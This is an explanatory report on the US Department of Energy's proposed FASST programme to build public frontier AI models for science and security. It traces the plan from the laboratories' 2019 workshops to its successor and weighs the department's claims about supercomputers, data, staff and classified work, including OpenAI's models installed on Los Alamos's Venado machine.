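# The Case for FASST: How the US Department of Energy and Its National Laboratories Argued for Public Frontier AI

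## What was FASST, and how did it grow out of the laboratories' 2023 report?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) was a programme that the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed in 2024 to build large, publicly owned AI models for science. DOE's 17 national laboratories would have turned their scientific data into training material, acquired new supercomputers, trained models on subjects such as materials and fusion, and used them in research, energy and nuclear security. FASST was still a proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. The Trump administration later replaced it with its own AI programme for science, the Genesis Mission.

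Much of the Department of Energy's work goes beyond energy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) traces the department's history to the Manhattan Project and gives its mission as meeting the country's energy, environmental and nuclear challenges. The department's Office of Science is the country's largest single supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear proliferation. Most of the research happens in the national laboratories, nearly all of which are run by contractors. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia work mainly for the NNSA, while Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley belong to the Office of Science. Staff from both groups of laboratories planned what became FASST, so nearly every document about it covers both weapons and open science.

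### From the 2019 town halls to the 2023 report

The planning started five years before the announcement, with four "town halls" on AI. Rick Stevens, an associate laboratory director at Argonne and later one of FASST's architects, told a conference audience that they would follow the pattern of the open meetings that had launched DOE's exascale programme in 2007, the effort to build supercomputers that perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. He expected about 200 people at each town hall (Stevens, 2019). Turnout was higher, with more than 1,300 scientists attending from the 17 laboratories, 39 companies and over 90 universities, according to the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (2020), which advises the Office of Science on computing.

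Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, associate directors at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley respectively, wrote up the results in *AI for Science* (2020). In September 2020 a subcommittee of the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee went further and recommended a ten-year initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale effort. Its members argued that commercial AI was insufficient because scientific data are often sparse, varied and unlabelled, and because scientists need methods that respect physical constraints and quantify their own uncertainty. The proposed initiative had four themes, which were applications, algorithms, software and new hardware. It had no separate theme for a very large model or for a stock of training data.

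Language models changed the plan. The laboratories held a second set of workshops in 2022, and Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023) published the synthesis the following May as *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. They recalled that in 2019 large gains had seemed likely to come from researchers adopting AI piecemeal, each group in its own field. They now thought this approach would leave DOE following others. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users while they were compiling the report, and they cited its popularity and the public worry about it as proof of urgency.

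The number of people involved in the new plan is a little unclear. Argonne National Laboratory's *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI* put attendance at the 2022 workshops at over 1,000, whereas Carter and colleagues gave a combined total of "well over a thousand" for 2019 and 2022. The programme committee, which had no laboratory directors or political appointees, consisted of three associate laboratory directors (Jonathan Carter of Lawrence Berkeley, Doug Kothe of Oak Ridge and Stevens), two programme directors (Rob Neely of Lawrence Livermore and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos) and a programme lead (John Feddema of Sandia).

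The committee built the report around six uses of AI, which it called "approaches":

1. Surrogate models imitate slow simulations. A neural network learns from a limited number of full runs and then predicts the outcome of new ones in a fraction of the time. One surrogate for a fusion-plasma code ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original.
2. Foundation models learn from broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One could read the design, manufacturing and test records of a nuclear weapon to help explain why a component failed, a search that now takes person-months.
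3. Property inference and inverse design work in opposite directions. Inference predicts a molecule's melting point or toxicity from its composition. Inverse design begins with the wish list (liquid at room temperature, high heat capacity, not toxic) and looks for molecules that satisfy it.
4. Prediction and control of complex engineered systems would let software retune a particle accelerator while it runs. Switching between experiments can cost operators hours of adjustment by hand.
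5. Autonomous discovery joins AI to robotics, so that a model helps choose the next experiment and machines carry it out. The committee hoped to search combinations of ingredients and processing conditions for new materials in days or weeks, where the work now takes many months.
6. AI for programming would adapt scientific software to new kinds of chip, which appear faster than programmers can rewrite their code.

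For all six, Carter and colleagues asked DOE for "campaigns" as large as the Exascale Computing Project, each with hundreds of participants. A campaign team would gather data from across the department, fill the gaps with simulated data, train and evaluate large models, and build the software and networks that several campaigns could share. These tasks already covered most of FASST's later structure.

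The most ambitious request came in the chapter on foundation models. Its contributors wanted models for chosen fields, such as materials or the physics of very dense, hot matter, each with nearly a human specialist's command of its field. They also wanted a working system that joined several of these models to conventional simulations. Outside ordinary text and images, they wrote, nobody had yet shown that such models could exist for science and national security, and getting there would take "a technical moonshot". This perhaps understated the evidence, since the same chapter cited a foundation model for weather and climate from Microsoft Research. Still, the founding document of FASST presented its central product as research that might not succeed.

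### From report to proposal, 2023–2024

The name came before the programme. In October 2023 the six committee members presented their findings to DOE's advisers, and the slides, *AI for Science, Energy and Security* by Stevens, Carter and colleagues, ended with the words "Frontiers of AI for Science, Security and Technology". On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told DOE, among other things, to work with outside partners on foundation models for science, energy and security, but provided no new money. DOE opened an Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December to coordinate the work.

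A small change of wording from those months shows that foundation models, one of the six approaches, were starting to absorb the other five. In the October slides, Stevens and colleagues thought it "possible" that sufficiently powerful foundation models could drive many of the uses in the 2023 report. By the end of May 2024, Stevens (2024), in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, thought it "likely", though he warned against considering only such models.

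Deputy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a basic-science model "like ChatGPT for English — but it speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. Helena Fu, who directed the new office, told Axios that DOE would work on problems that companies would not or could not invest in, rather than build a chatbot that suggests holidays or summarises essays.

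Little else was public at that stage. Three weeks later, Stevens gave DOE's computing advisers what he called a "sketch of a plan", as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024). The sketch was far more detailed than anything DOE's leadership had released, and it included a list of 11 possible models. But it was still one associate director's outline, and his figures were not official commitments.

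The Department of Energy (DOE) released its roadmap for FASST on 16 July, six days after two senators publicised a bill to authorise the programme. *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024) set the goal of building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said FASST would build on DOE's record as the country's steward of advanced supercomputing and research infrastructure "to provide a national capability in AI".

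On 12 September DOE asked the public for comments. Much was still undecided four months after the announcement. In the full notice (Department of Energy, 2024), officials asked which kinds of scientific data to prepare first, how to divide computing time between large training runs and other work, whether to publish the finished models given the security risks, and how FASST should be organised. The deadline was 11 November. In December, citing "overwhelming public interest", they reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, four weeks into the next administration. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still called FASST a "proposed initiative", but some descriptions treated it as already established. For example, the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, *The Decade Ahead*, said that DOE "has created" FASST as a decade-long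 research and construction effort.

### The four pillars

The Department of Energy (DOE) divided FASST into four "pillars": AI-ready data, computing, models and applications. *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of DOE slides from September, gives the fullest short account.

The data pillar would take in classified and unclassified records that DOE's facilities already hold: measurements from particle accelerators, X-ray sources and genomics centres, and the output of simulations. It would turn these into datasets clean and consistent enough for training models, and DOE would share them with partners where security allowed. The term "AI-ready" was loose, but in practice it covers cleaning, labelling and formatting the data, then tokenizing it, or cutting it into small units that a model can process. Stevens treated this as the step that would determine how fast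 all the others could proceed.

For computing, DOE would build on its existing supercomputers and its contracts with chip and computer makers to develop more energy-efficient machines designed for AI, along with fast networks and storage. Stevens wanted the AI machines to be separate from the general-purpose ones on which other scientists run their simulations.

With data and machines in place, the laboratories could train the models. Stevens listed 11, most of them covering a broad field such as the electricity grid, biology, particle physics, manufacturing or nuclear security. A "knowledge integration" model would absorb the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and manage exchanges between the other models. He also drew two separate branches of models, one for open science and one for national security.

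The applications pillar would adapt these general models to particular jobs, such as running an experiment or speeding up a simulation. Under this pillar, DOE also planned to connect models to autonomous laboratories, where robots carry out experiments with little human help. Every experiment would produce new data for the first pillar.

For example, suppose a laboratory wants a battery electrolyte that needs little lithium. Its staff would collect simulations of candidate compounds, measurements from X-ray and neutron facilities, published papers, and notebooks recording both failed and successful attempts. Once converted, this data would be used to train Stevens' proposed model for materials and chemistry on one of the new machines. A battery team would then tune that model for its own problem and use it to find promising compounds. A robotic laboratory would make and test the best candidates,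 and the results, including failures, would be added to the dataset for the next round of training.

Parts of this had already happened on a small scale. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another of the 17, had worked with Microsoft to find a battery material that uses 70% less lithium, and DOE officials cited this work repeatedly. Axios described it as a proof of concept, which seems right. The work supports the claim that AI can shorten a search for materials, but it is weak evidence that DOE could train a leading model itself, because the laboratory's partner was a large AI company.

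### What "frontier" meant, and what DOE would do with the models

In the AI industry, a frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time. The term normally refers to general-purpose systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which Stevens used as a yardstick. (Frontier is also the name of Oak Ridge's exascale supercomputer.) DOE used the word more narrowly. Its September slides promised "frontier-scale models" for science, with the size and computing power of the leading commercial systems but different training data and users. In FedScoop's *Deputy Energy secretary sees role in counteracting AI industry’s ‘profit motive’*, an interviewer asked Turk whether the "national AI capability" would be a government version of GPT or a scientific one. Turk said he did not expect one AI to serve every purpose. He said there might be more general services like ChatGPT, but there would also be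 systems that learn from physics or biology data to work on problems in those fields. FASST can fairly be described as an attempt to make the laboratories a public home of frontier AI, though DOE did not use that phrase.

Statements about the programme often don't distinguish between building models, hosting them and testing them. Building means that the laboratories train a model themselves and control its data and design. This was the core of FASST, and Argonne had already begun trying it with AuroraGPT, a project to train foundation models for science. Stevens listed eight working groups for AuroraGPT, with tasks ranging from data preparation to safety evaluation and distribution.

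Hosting means using a laboratory's own computers to run a model that somebody else has trained. It gives scientists a useful tool quickly, but leaves the main decisions about the model with its developer. Stevens recommended something similar as a temporary measure, saying that teams should start writing applications on openly available models at once and swap in better models as they appeared. Buying access to a company's service requires even less of a laboratory. Staff at Pacific Northwest were already using ChatGPT without FASST in 2024, according to FedScoop.

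Testing means probing a model for dangerous abilities, whoever built it. The NNSA was already testing AI models under the 2023 executive order when Turk announced FASST, and he told FedScoop that DOE had relationships with Anthropic and other AI companies for this work. Officials argued that building models would improve testing, because a department that trains large models learns how they behave at scale and can better predict and manage their risks. That is plausible, but the NNSA had started its tests without a frontier-scale model of its own, so the need for testing does not alone show that DOE needs to build one.

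## Why did DOE say its supercomputers, data and scientists suited it to build frontier AI?

DOE officials argued that the department already had most of what a developer of frontier AI needs. AIP reported that Stevens told DOE's computing advisers "we have all the ingredients to make huge progress in AI" and that only a mandate had been missing. Granholm made the same argument more briefly in her July 2024 statement, which called DOE "the nation's steward of advanced supercomputing".

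Granholm added little detail. At a budget hearing on 22 May 2024, two weeks after Turk announced FASST, she told senators that the country had the top two exascale computers and that these were "obviously important for AI as well", according to a Forbes transcript (2024). She also called DOE "uniquely positioned" to advance AI and quantum computing. In her written statement, *Testimony of Secretary Jennifer M. Granholm* (2024), she requested money for foundation models without naming FASST. That autumn she told an Nvidia conference that researchers and companies could use DOE's supercomputers and try out new AI chips on its test systems, as GovCIO Media's *Energy Exploring AI in Clean Energy, Supercomputing* reported. In her December farewell to the laboratories, *Secretary of Energy Jennifer M. Granholm Farewell Remarks* (2025), she praised the exascale machines but did not mention AI or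 FASST.

Helena Fu, a less senior official, made the fuller case on 12 September 2024, in testimony to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on the bill to authorise FASST. In *Testimony of Helena Fu*, Fu (2024) claimed that DOE ran the world's two fastest supercomputers, produced more scientific data than anyone else, had helped to design the chips behind leading AI models, and had the country's largest skilled scientific workforce.

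Shaun Gleason, who coordinates open-science and security work at Oak Ridge, testified beside her. Gleason (2024), in *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason*, said that the views were his own and that he had not come to give opinions on legislation. His evidence therefore covers what the laboratories could do, and he did not endorse FASST. He made the strongest claim about the supercomputers, saying that scientists could use them to "train and test the largest AI foundation models".

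The laboratory directors were more reserved. In July 2024, the month of the FASST roadmap, the National Laboratory Directors Council published *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in a Competitive Future* (2024), which never mentions FASST. AI is one of seven areas of science it recommends pursuing, and it gets two short paragraphs, about as much as microelectronics. The paper does list the same strengths as Fu (computing, large datasets and partnerships with industry), so it is decent evidence that the directors accepted her premises but weak evidence that they wanted this particular programme.

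The Department of Energy kept making this argument after FASST ended. On a later page, *What is Super Intelligence?*, it promises a platform that combines "world-class computing, unique scientific datasets, experimental facilities" and quantum computing.

### Why not use a commercial model?

Eight months before DOE announced FASST, Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, asked senators why DOE should not simply use commercial systems such as GPT-4. He thought researchers should use them "as much as possible" where they were the best tool and their openness did no harm. But he thought they would not be enough, for three reasons. Companies would never train their models deeply on the data in DOE's laboratories. Scientists running dangerous or expensive equipment needed models whose training data they knew and whose outputs they could check. Some of the work also had to be done on secure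 computers.

The second gap came up again at the 2024 hearing, when Senator Angus King read out a poem about the committee that ChatGPT had written for him. He pointed out that it included a senator from Texas, although the committee had none. Fu replied that companies had trained such models on human writing from the internet, whereas FASST would use scientific data of known origin. She said electricity grid operators needed complete trust in that data because a mistake could turn the lights off, according to the transcript in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

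Her answer was too simple. Stevens' plan included a model that would read the scientific literature, which is also human writing. Accurate training data also doesn't guarantee accurate outputs. A model trained on perfect records of a power grid can still predict badly when the grid enters a state the records don't cover. Knowing what data a model was trained on makes it easier to find out why it failed, but operators would still need to test it.

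By 2024 Stevens had added an economic argument. He said companies were interested in scientific models but "can't afford to do it", because DOE's data was so extensive that they lacked the resources to train consumer products on it. The leading companies were spending far more on AI than DOE was, so it is hard to believe that they lacked the resources. The argument makes more sense as a claim about returns, since a company has little reason to train a model on particle-physics data if nobody will pay much for the result. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the committee and co-sponsored the FASST bill, made this version of the argument, saying that work such as nuclear security and genomics did not yet have an established commercial market.

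Manchin also asked whether DOE and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, were duplicating each other's work. Fu replied that the foundation trains people and gives grants across the country, while DOE assembles large teams and facilities for specific problems. This was a reasonable argument for choosing DOE if the government was going to build a very large model.

### The supercomputers

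DOE's claim to the two fastest supercomputers rests on the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of how fast machines solve an enormous set of linear equations using numbers that each take up 64 bits of memory. Physicists often want this precision because small rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps in a simulation. Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic, and developers mostly train them with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. AI chips therefore have tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers very quickly. The Top500 test doesn't measure that speed or how well a machine can keep one training run going for weeks. Entry is also voluntary, and many companies don't submit their machines.

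The most detailed critic of DOE's claims was Glenn Lockwood, who published his reply to DOE's request for comments in November 2024 as *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...*. He had left a job at a DOE laboratory partly because he thought its supercomputing plans were drifting away from the rest of the technology industry, and by then he worked in AI infrastructure. He said that his opinions were his own and that any resemblance to "corporate shilling" was coincidental. His employment is still relevant, since much of his advice was for DOE to do things the way his industry does.

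One of Lockwood's examples shows how misleading the ranking can be. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), in 54 days. Lockwood estimated that Meta's cluster could do about 0.95 billion billion 64-bit calculations a second. Georgia Tourassi, an associate laboratory director at Oak Ridge, told Congress that Frontier can do 1.2 billion billion, so it would rank higher. But Lockwood calculated that Frontier would have needed at least three to six months to train the same model, even if nobody else had used it during that time.

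Processor counts are also an unreliable guide. Frontier has about 38,000 graphics processors, more than twice as many as Meta used for that model, but they are older and less suited to the job. Still, the counts show roughly how fast the companies were expanding. Aurora has about 64,000 graphics processors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started up a cluster of 100,000 in 2024, and the following year Amazon opened one for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 of its own AI chips.

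DOE's best reply is that its machines can train very large models, even if slowly. Gleason told the senators that Oak Ridge had worked with Microsoft and the chip maker AMD on software that could train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. That is a technical achievement, but it is far from a finished model. Lockwood thought a trillion parameters would at least double his estimate of the training time. Stevens, too, expected that FASST's models could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, which is why he wanted new ones. The existing machines are therefore good evidence that DOE can build and run very large computers, but not that it had spare capacity for frontier AI.

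### The data

Stevens told the Senate in 2023 that DOE's scientific data was "thousands of times" larger than the training sets of the biggest AI models at the time. He did not show a calculation, but a rough one suggests he was right about the volume. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. Stevens described DOE's holdings in exabytes. One exabyte is a million terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of Llama 3.1's training set.

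The number of bytes in a dataset is a bad measure of how much a model can learn from it. For example, a team at an X-ray facility might want to know how a crystal changes as it heats up. The detector takes thousands of pictures a second, each a grid of numbers recording how much X-ray light hit each point. Many of the pictures are blank or almost identical. The rest mean very little without the crystal's composition and temperature, the energy of the beam and the position of the detector, some of which may be recorded only in a notebook. Before training, somebody has to throw out the useless pictures, correct for faulty pixels, match each remaining picture to the right conditions and convert the units to a common standard. A million pictures might yield a few hundred useful examples of how the crystal's structure depends on temperature.

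Simulations raise a different problem. A supercomputer can produce a petabyte of data from one fluid-dynamics program, but all of it follows from the same equations and a few starting conditions. A surrogate model trained on this data will also learn the program's mistakes.

The National Laboratory Directors Council acknowledged the problem, writing that research facilities typically operate locally and produce "heterogeneous datasets", and that researchers lack the tools to combine them at scale. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told DOE that difficulties with data from across the laboratories were a "significant barrier" to new foundation models. This perhaps helps the case for FASST, since paying to convert the data was one of its main purposes. But it also means that DOE had not yet turned most of the data it owned into a training set.

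Fu told the committee that DOE had already digitised one entire collection and made it available to scientists and companies. It consists of the long reviews of proposed projects that federal agencies produce under the National Environmental Policy Act, which used to end up in binders on a shelf. Digitising them was useful, but they are ordinary written documents, the kind of data that language models already handle best. Turning detector readings from dozens of different instruments into training data would be much harder.

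At the Nvidia conference, she argued that better reasoning would only bring AI developers "to the door" of the laboratories, because further progress would require access to real scientific systems. For example, a model can propose a new alloy, but somebody has to make and measure it. If she was right, DOE's experimental facilities may be more valuable to AI development than its archives, because they can produce the specific data a model lacks. The argument supports a partnership in which a company supplies the model as well as it supports DOE building its own.

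### The scientists and the chips

Speakers gave different figures for the laboratories' scientists and other staff. The Department of Energy's roadmap announcement cited "the 40,000 scientists at the national labs". Fu gave the Senate the same figure, but included "scientists, engineers, researchers, and support personnel". Nine months earlier, Fu (2023) had used those same words to describe a workforce of over 70,000. Gleason counted about 70,000 employees, and the directors nearly 80,000. The laboratories employ tens of thousands of people with technical skills, but 40,000 is probably too high a count of scientists alone.

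It would be more useful to know how many of DOE's scientists could train a large model. Stevens told the Senate in 2023 that the leading AI groups had around 1,000 researchers and developers working on a small number of systems, and that relatively few institutions had such teams. His plan for FASST assumed a great deal of hiring. The laboratories did have people who could judge whether a model's answers were any good. Gleason said he could find someone at Oak Ridge with deep expertise in every scientific field that interested him. An AI company would struggle to match that range of expertise, which matters most for checking a model's work, including when someone else built the model.

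Fu made the most ambitious of the four claims, that DOE had worked with industry through the Exascale Computing Project to "co-design and develop critical components" of the chips behind today's leading AI models. She did not name the components.

Lockwood read the history differently. Summit, Oak Ridge's flagship machine before Frontier, was the first large DOE supercomputer whose Nvidia processors had tensor cores, a feature that later became indispensable for AI. He noted that Summit's 2018 launch announcement did not mention them, and concluded that the machine had no influence on their development. He was a little unfair about what came next, because DOE's scientists saw the value of tensor cores early. Two teams won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, that year for work that used Summit's tensor cores, and one of them trained a neural network to find extreme weather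 in climate data. But this early use doesn't show that DOE's scientists helped design the feature.

The directors' paper supports DOE's case better. It credits the laboratories with breakthroughs in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print the finest patterns on advanced chips, including AI chips. That work contributed to chipmaking in general and long predates both the Exascale Computing Project and FASST.

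Lockwood also argued that DOE could no longer steer the chip market with its own orders. Almost half of Nvidia's revenue in a recent quarter came from four customers, each buying more than DOE's science and weapons computing programmes could afford. He advised DOE to adapt its methods to the chips that AI companies wanted, for example by having its scientists ask what it would take to get the same results with 16-bit arithmetic instead of assuming that they need 64-bit.

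DOE can reply that it still matters to smaller suppliers. Sandia Lab News (2024) described a partnership between the three weapons laboratories and Cerebras, a company that makes AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. The team had simulated the motion of molecules 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer could. The partnership shows DOE helping to find a scientific use for a new kind of chip. It also supports Lockwood's advice, because the scientists gained the speed by adapting their software to hardware from the AI industry.

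### Speed, partners and the meaning of "foundation model"

Lockwood doubted that DOE could buy machines quickly enough. The department asked for bids for Frontier in 2018, and the machine entered the Top500 in June 2022. By contrast, he said, xAI and Nvidia had taken less than three weeks to go from installing the first rack of an exascale machine to running the first job. This comparison favours the companies because it leaves out the time they spent on planning, construction and chip design, whereas Frontier's four years include the development of new hardware. DOE also gained from the longer process, since the exascale programme, according to Fu, produced machines that used a tenth of the power experts had once predicted. But Lockwood's main point is still right, because AI chips improve so quickly that a buyer who chooses them years in advance risks ending up with an outdated machine.

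In June 2025 Harriet Kung, then acting director of the Office of Science, and other officials also called for faster ways to set up partnerships with industry, according to Nextgov's *Public-private partnerships need more ‘efficiency,’ Energy official says* (2025).

Faster contracts would not necessarily attract the companies with the best models. Lockwood distinguished firms that sell technology to others, such as AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, from firms that build AI for their own purposes, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The first group wants DOE's business, but the second already has plenty of money and loses valuable staff time to every government project. Support for the FASST bill fits this distinction fairly well. Manchin submitted a letter from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which supply chips or computers and are not leading developers of AI models.

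Lockwood also complained that DOE's experts used "foundation model" to mean two different things. They promised trillion-parameter models for science, but cited in support papers on models with a few billion parameters, which take only hours to train. He wanted DOE to leave the trillion-parameter models to industry, partly because of the cost and partly because a large general language model tends to outperform a smaller one specialised in a single field. He was much more positive about the small models, because DOE's data would be valuable for them. Its scientists could also use a company's frontier model to write training examples for their own small models.

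DOE's best answer is that Lockwood's evidence about size comes from language models. A model that predicts how a fusion plasma behaves learns from measurements and simulations, and a bigger chatbot doesn't obviously replace it. That seems right to a point, but such a model may not need frontier-scale computing, so the answer supports DOE's work on scientific AI better than its promise of the world's most powerful systems.

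In 2023, Intel announced plans for scientific models with up to a trillion parameters on Aurora, Argonne's supercomputer, but the AuroraGPT team began with a model of seven billion. AI companies' general models kept improving, and by late 2026 they were doing advanced work in science and mathematics without DOE having to convert its archives first. Stevens was probably right that these models could not learn from records missing from their training data, but scientists needed those records less than he had suggested.

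## How did nuclear-security expertise enter the argument?

The second S in FASST stood for security, and officials and laboratory leaders drew on the laboratories' nuclear work to make three claims: that weapons scientists needed AI trained and run on classified data, that the laboratories knew how to protect dangerous knowledge, and that their staff could judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Speakers tended not to separate these claims, although a reason to host or test a frontier model is not necessarily a reason to build one.

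### The precedent of simulation

All three claims drew on the weapons laboratories' experience with simulation. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but the laboratories still had to tell the government each year whether the ageing stockpile would work, so they turned to simulation. Physicists wrote programs that divide a warhead into millions of small cells and calculate, step by step, how the material in each one moves, heats up and reacts. They checked the results against records of old tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

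Jennifer Gaudioso, who runs Sandia's computing research centre, told this story to Congress's Joint Economic Committee four weeks after Turk announced FASST. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Gaudioso (2024) quoted Victor Reis, the DOE official then in charge of weapons programmes, who had warned that without enough simulation within ten years "we will need to go back to testing". DOE responded with the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, under which Sandia, Livermore and Los Alamos worked with companies on a series of supercomputers. In *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee*, Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil (2025), said that researchers set out in 1995 to increase computing power 3,000-fold within a decade, and that El Capitan, installed in 2024, is nearly 30,000 times faster than that goal. In July the NNSA (2026)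 announced plans for two more machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision.

Gaudioso described FASST as a plan to build, saying the laboratories would focus on "training, testing, and validating frontier foundation models".

The history is a weaker argument for the laboratories building their own frontier models than it looks. They bought their supercomputers from companies such as Cray but wrote the weapons simulations themselves, because nobody else had the knowledge or a reason to. It isn't obvious whether a frontier model is more like a weapons simulation, which the laboratories should build, or a supercomputer, which they should buy and write their own software to use with. Gaudioso also said that Sandia chose its AI research partly by asking which tools industry was unlikely to supply, and by 2024 industry was already supplying very capable general models.

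The laboratories also had more influence over their suppliers in the earlier period than in 2024, when no leading AI company needed DOE's help to survive. Gaudioso quoted a Cray executive who said that Sandia's Red Storm supercomputer project had "saved Cray".

### Why weapons scientists wanted AI on classified data

Stevens told the Senate in 2023 that some AI work had to stay on secure computers. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, made the claim more fully in February 2025. In *Testimony of Dr. Thomas Mason* (Mason, 2025), he said that full-time access to large classified computers at the laboratories was "a must" and that DOE had to convert its classified data into a form AI could use.

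This data includes the results of past weapons tests, which nobody can easily repeat. Scientific American reported that the Genesis Mission, FASST's successor, would use AI to search these results along with unclassified nuclear research, some of it still in handwritten notes or on film. The laboratories can't send secret records to a commercial chatbot over the internet, so any model that reads them has to run on a classified network.

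That determines where the model runs, but not who trains it. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a weapon component is corroding. The laboratory could install a company's finished model on a classified computer and connect it to a search program, which would find the relevant inspection reports and pass them to the model with the engineer's question. The secrets would stay in the reports, and the model would provide a general ability to read and reason. If that worked badly, staff could train the same model further on classified records, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Training from scratch makes more sense for data that looks nothing like text, such as X-ray images of an imploding metal shell, but that model could be much smaller than a frontier one. The need for classified AI is therefore a strong reason to host models and build specialised ones, but a weak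 reason to build the largest models.

Mason later made a similar distinction between what industry would and would not supply. In OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), a recorded discussion with Budil, he expected companies to produce good AI tools for finance, personnel and maintenance, because running a laboratory is much like running any large organisation. But he said there was "no commercial market for nuclear weapons", so the laboratories could not expect industry to solve all their weapons problems. He showed a research assistant that Los Alamos had built itself for one type of work, designing explosive charges. It surveys the scientific literature, proposes designs, tests them on fast surrogate models and then improves them.

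### What Mason and Budil asked for in February 2025

Mason and Budil testified to a House subcommittee on 12 February 2025, about three weeks after Granholm left office. Neither named FASST in their written testimony.

Mason said the main lesson of Los Alamos's work on AI was that "we are not operating at the required scale", and he called for a national initiative. He repeated Fu's claim, almost word for word, that DOE had helped develop critical components for the computers behind leading AI models. He also cited his predecessor, Charles McMillan, who had come out of retirement to work with Fu on DOE's AI plans because he thought AI could make research 10 to 100 times faster. McMillan was due to testify at the Senate's FASST hearing in September 2024, but died in a car accident the week before.

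Mason's request still differed from FASST because he looked to companies for the most capable models. He wanted the initiative to apply "the best AI tools, systems, and approaches" that US industry had to offer. He kept most of the rest of the plan, asking for public money for computers, data preparation and staff, and he expected DOE's experiments to provide data for "bespoke models". Under his proposal, the government would get access to the companies' models, and the companies would work with the laboratories to train them on DOE's scientific data. Stevens had justified public models partly by arguing that companies would never train deeply on that data, but Mason was in effect inviting them to do so.

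Working with companies would give DOE less control over training than Stevens and Fu had wanted, but Mason's colleague Jason Pruet saw no alternative. Pruet was one of the six committee members behind the 2023 report and now ran Los Alamos's national security AI office. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), he said that companies were so far ahead, and investing so much, that partnership with them was "the only possible path". He still wanted the government to pay for large AI machines that universities could use, as it had paid for particle accelerators after the Second World War.

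Budil talked more about how Livermore used AI than about AI policy. She told the subcommittee that El Capitan's 44,000 graphics processors made it "an ideal machine for AI investigations", according to the transcript in the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025). In one example in her written testimony, researchers began with the performance they wanted from a shaped charge, an explosive that produces a focused cutting jet, and used AI to guide simulations towards a design that achieved it. Livermore was also combining machine learning with simulations to design better targets for its fusion laser. These are examples of the surrogates and inverse design in the 2023 report. They show why a weapons laboratory would want AI and a very large computer in the same building, but none of them needed a frontier model.

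### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos had already started doing what Mason recommended. On 30 January 2025, OpenAI announced that it and Microsoft would install an OpenAI reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos said it would move Venado to a classified network for national security research. Livermore and Sandia would share the machine.

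Mason told the House subcommittee that OpenAI would provide its "raw model weights", meaning the trained model's parameters. AI companies usually keep the weights of their best models on their own servers, and customers send questions to them over the internet. With the weights on Venado, weapons scientists could ask the model about secret work without any of it leaving the classified network.

OpenAI kept some say over how the laboratories would use its models. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. A laboratory that had trained its own model could make those decisions without involving a supplier.

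The NNSA (2025) reported that the models were running on the classified network by 28 August 2025, seven months after the announcement. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. The planned work included studying how plutonium ages and making sure safeguards against biological threats were effective.

Seven months is very fast for DOE, but Los Alamos already had the computer. Mason said the laboratory had agreed to buy Venado from Nvidia four years earlier, and he doubted that it could get such a machine now. So Venado is decent evidence for the part of FASST that called for public investment in AI computers. It is also evidence against the idea that DOE had to train a frontier model before its weapons scientists could use one.

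Much less is known about what the scientists have achieved with it. The breakthroughs that the NNSA listed in its announcement, in areas such as materials and disease treatment, came from Venado's first year, before OpenAI's models were running on the classified network. In 2026, after a year of the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the laboratories were using the models more, which shows demand but not results. That June the NNSA (2026) announced a more concrete achievement: an experimental flight-test vehicle called Aires Tide had gone from design to flight testing unusually quickly and at lower cost. But the NNSA credited AI together with supercomputing and 3D printing, so AI's contribution is unclear, and the vehicle is not evidence about Venado specifically. Weapons scientists may also have important results that they cannot publish.

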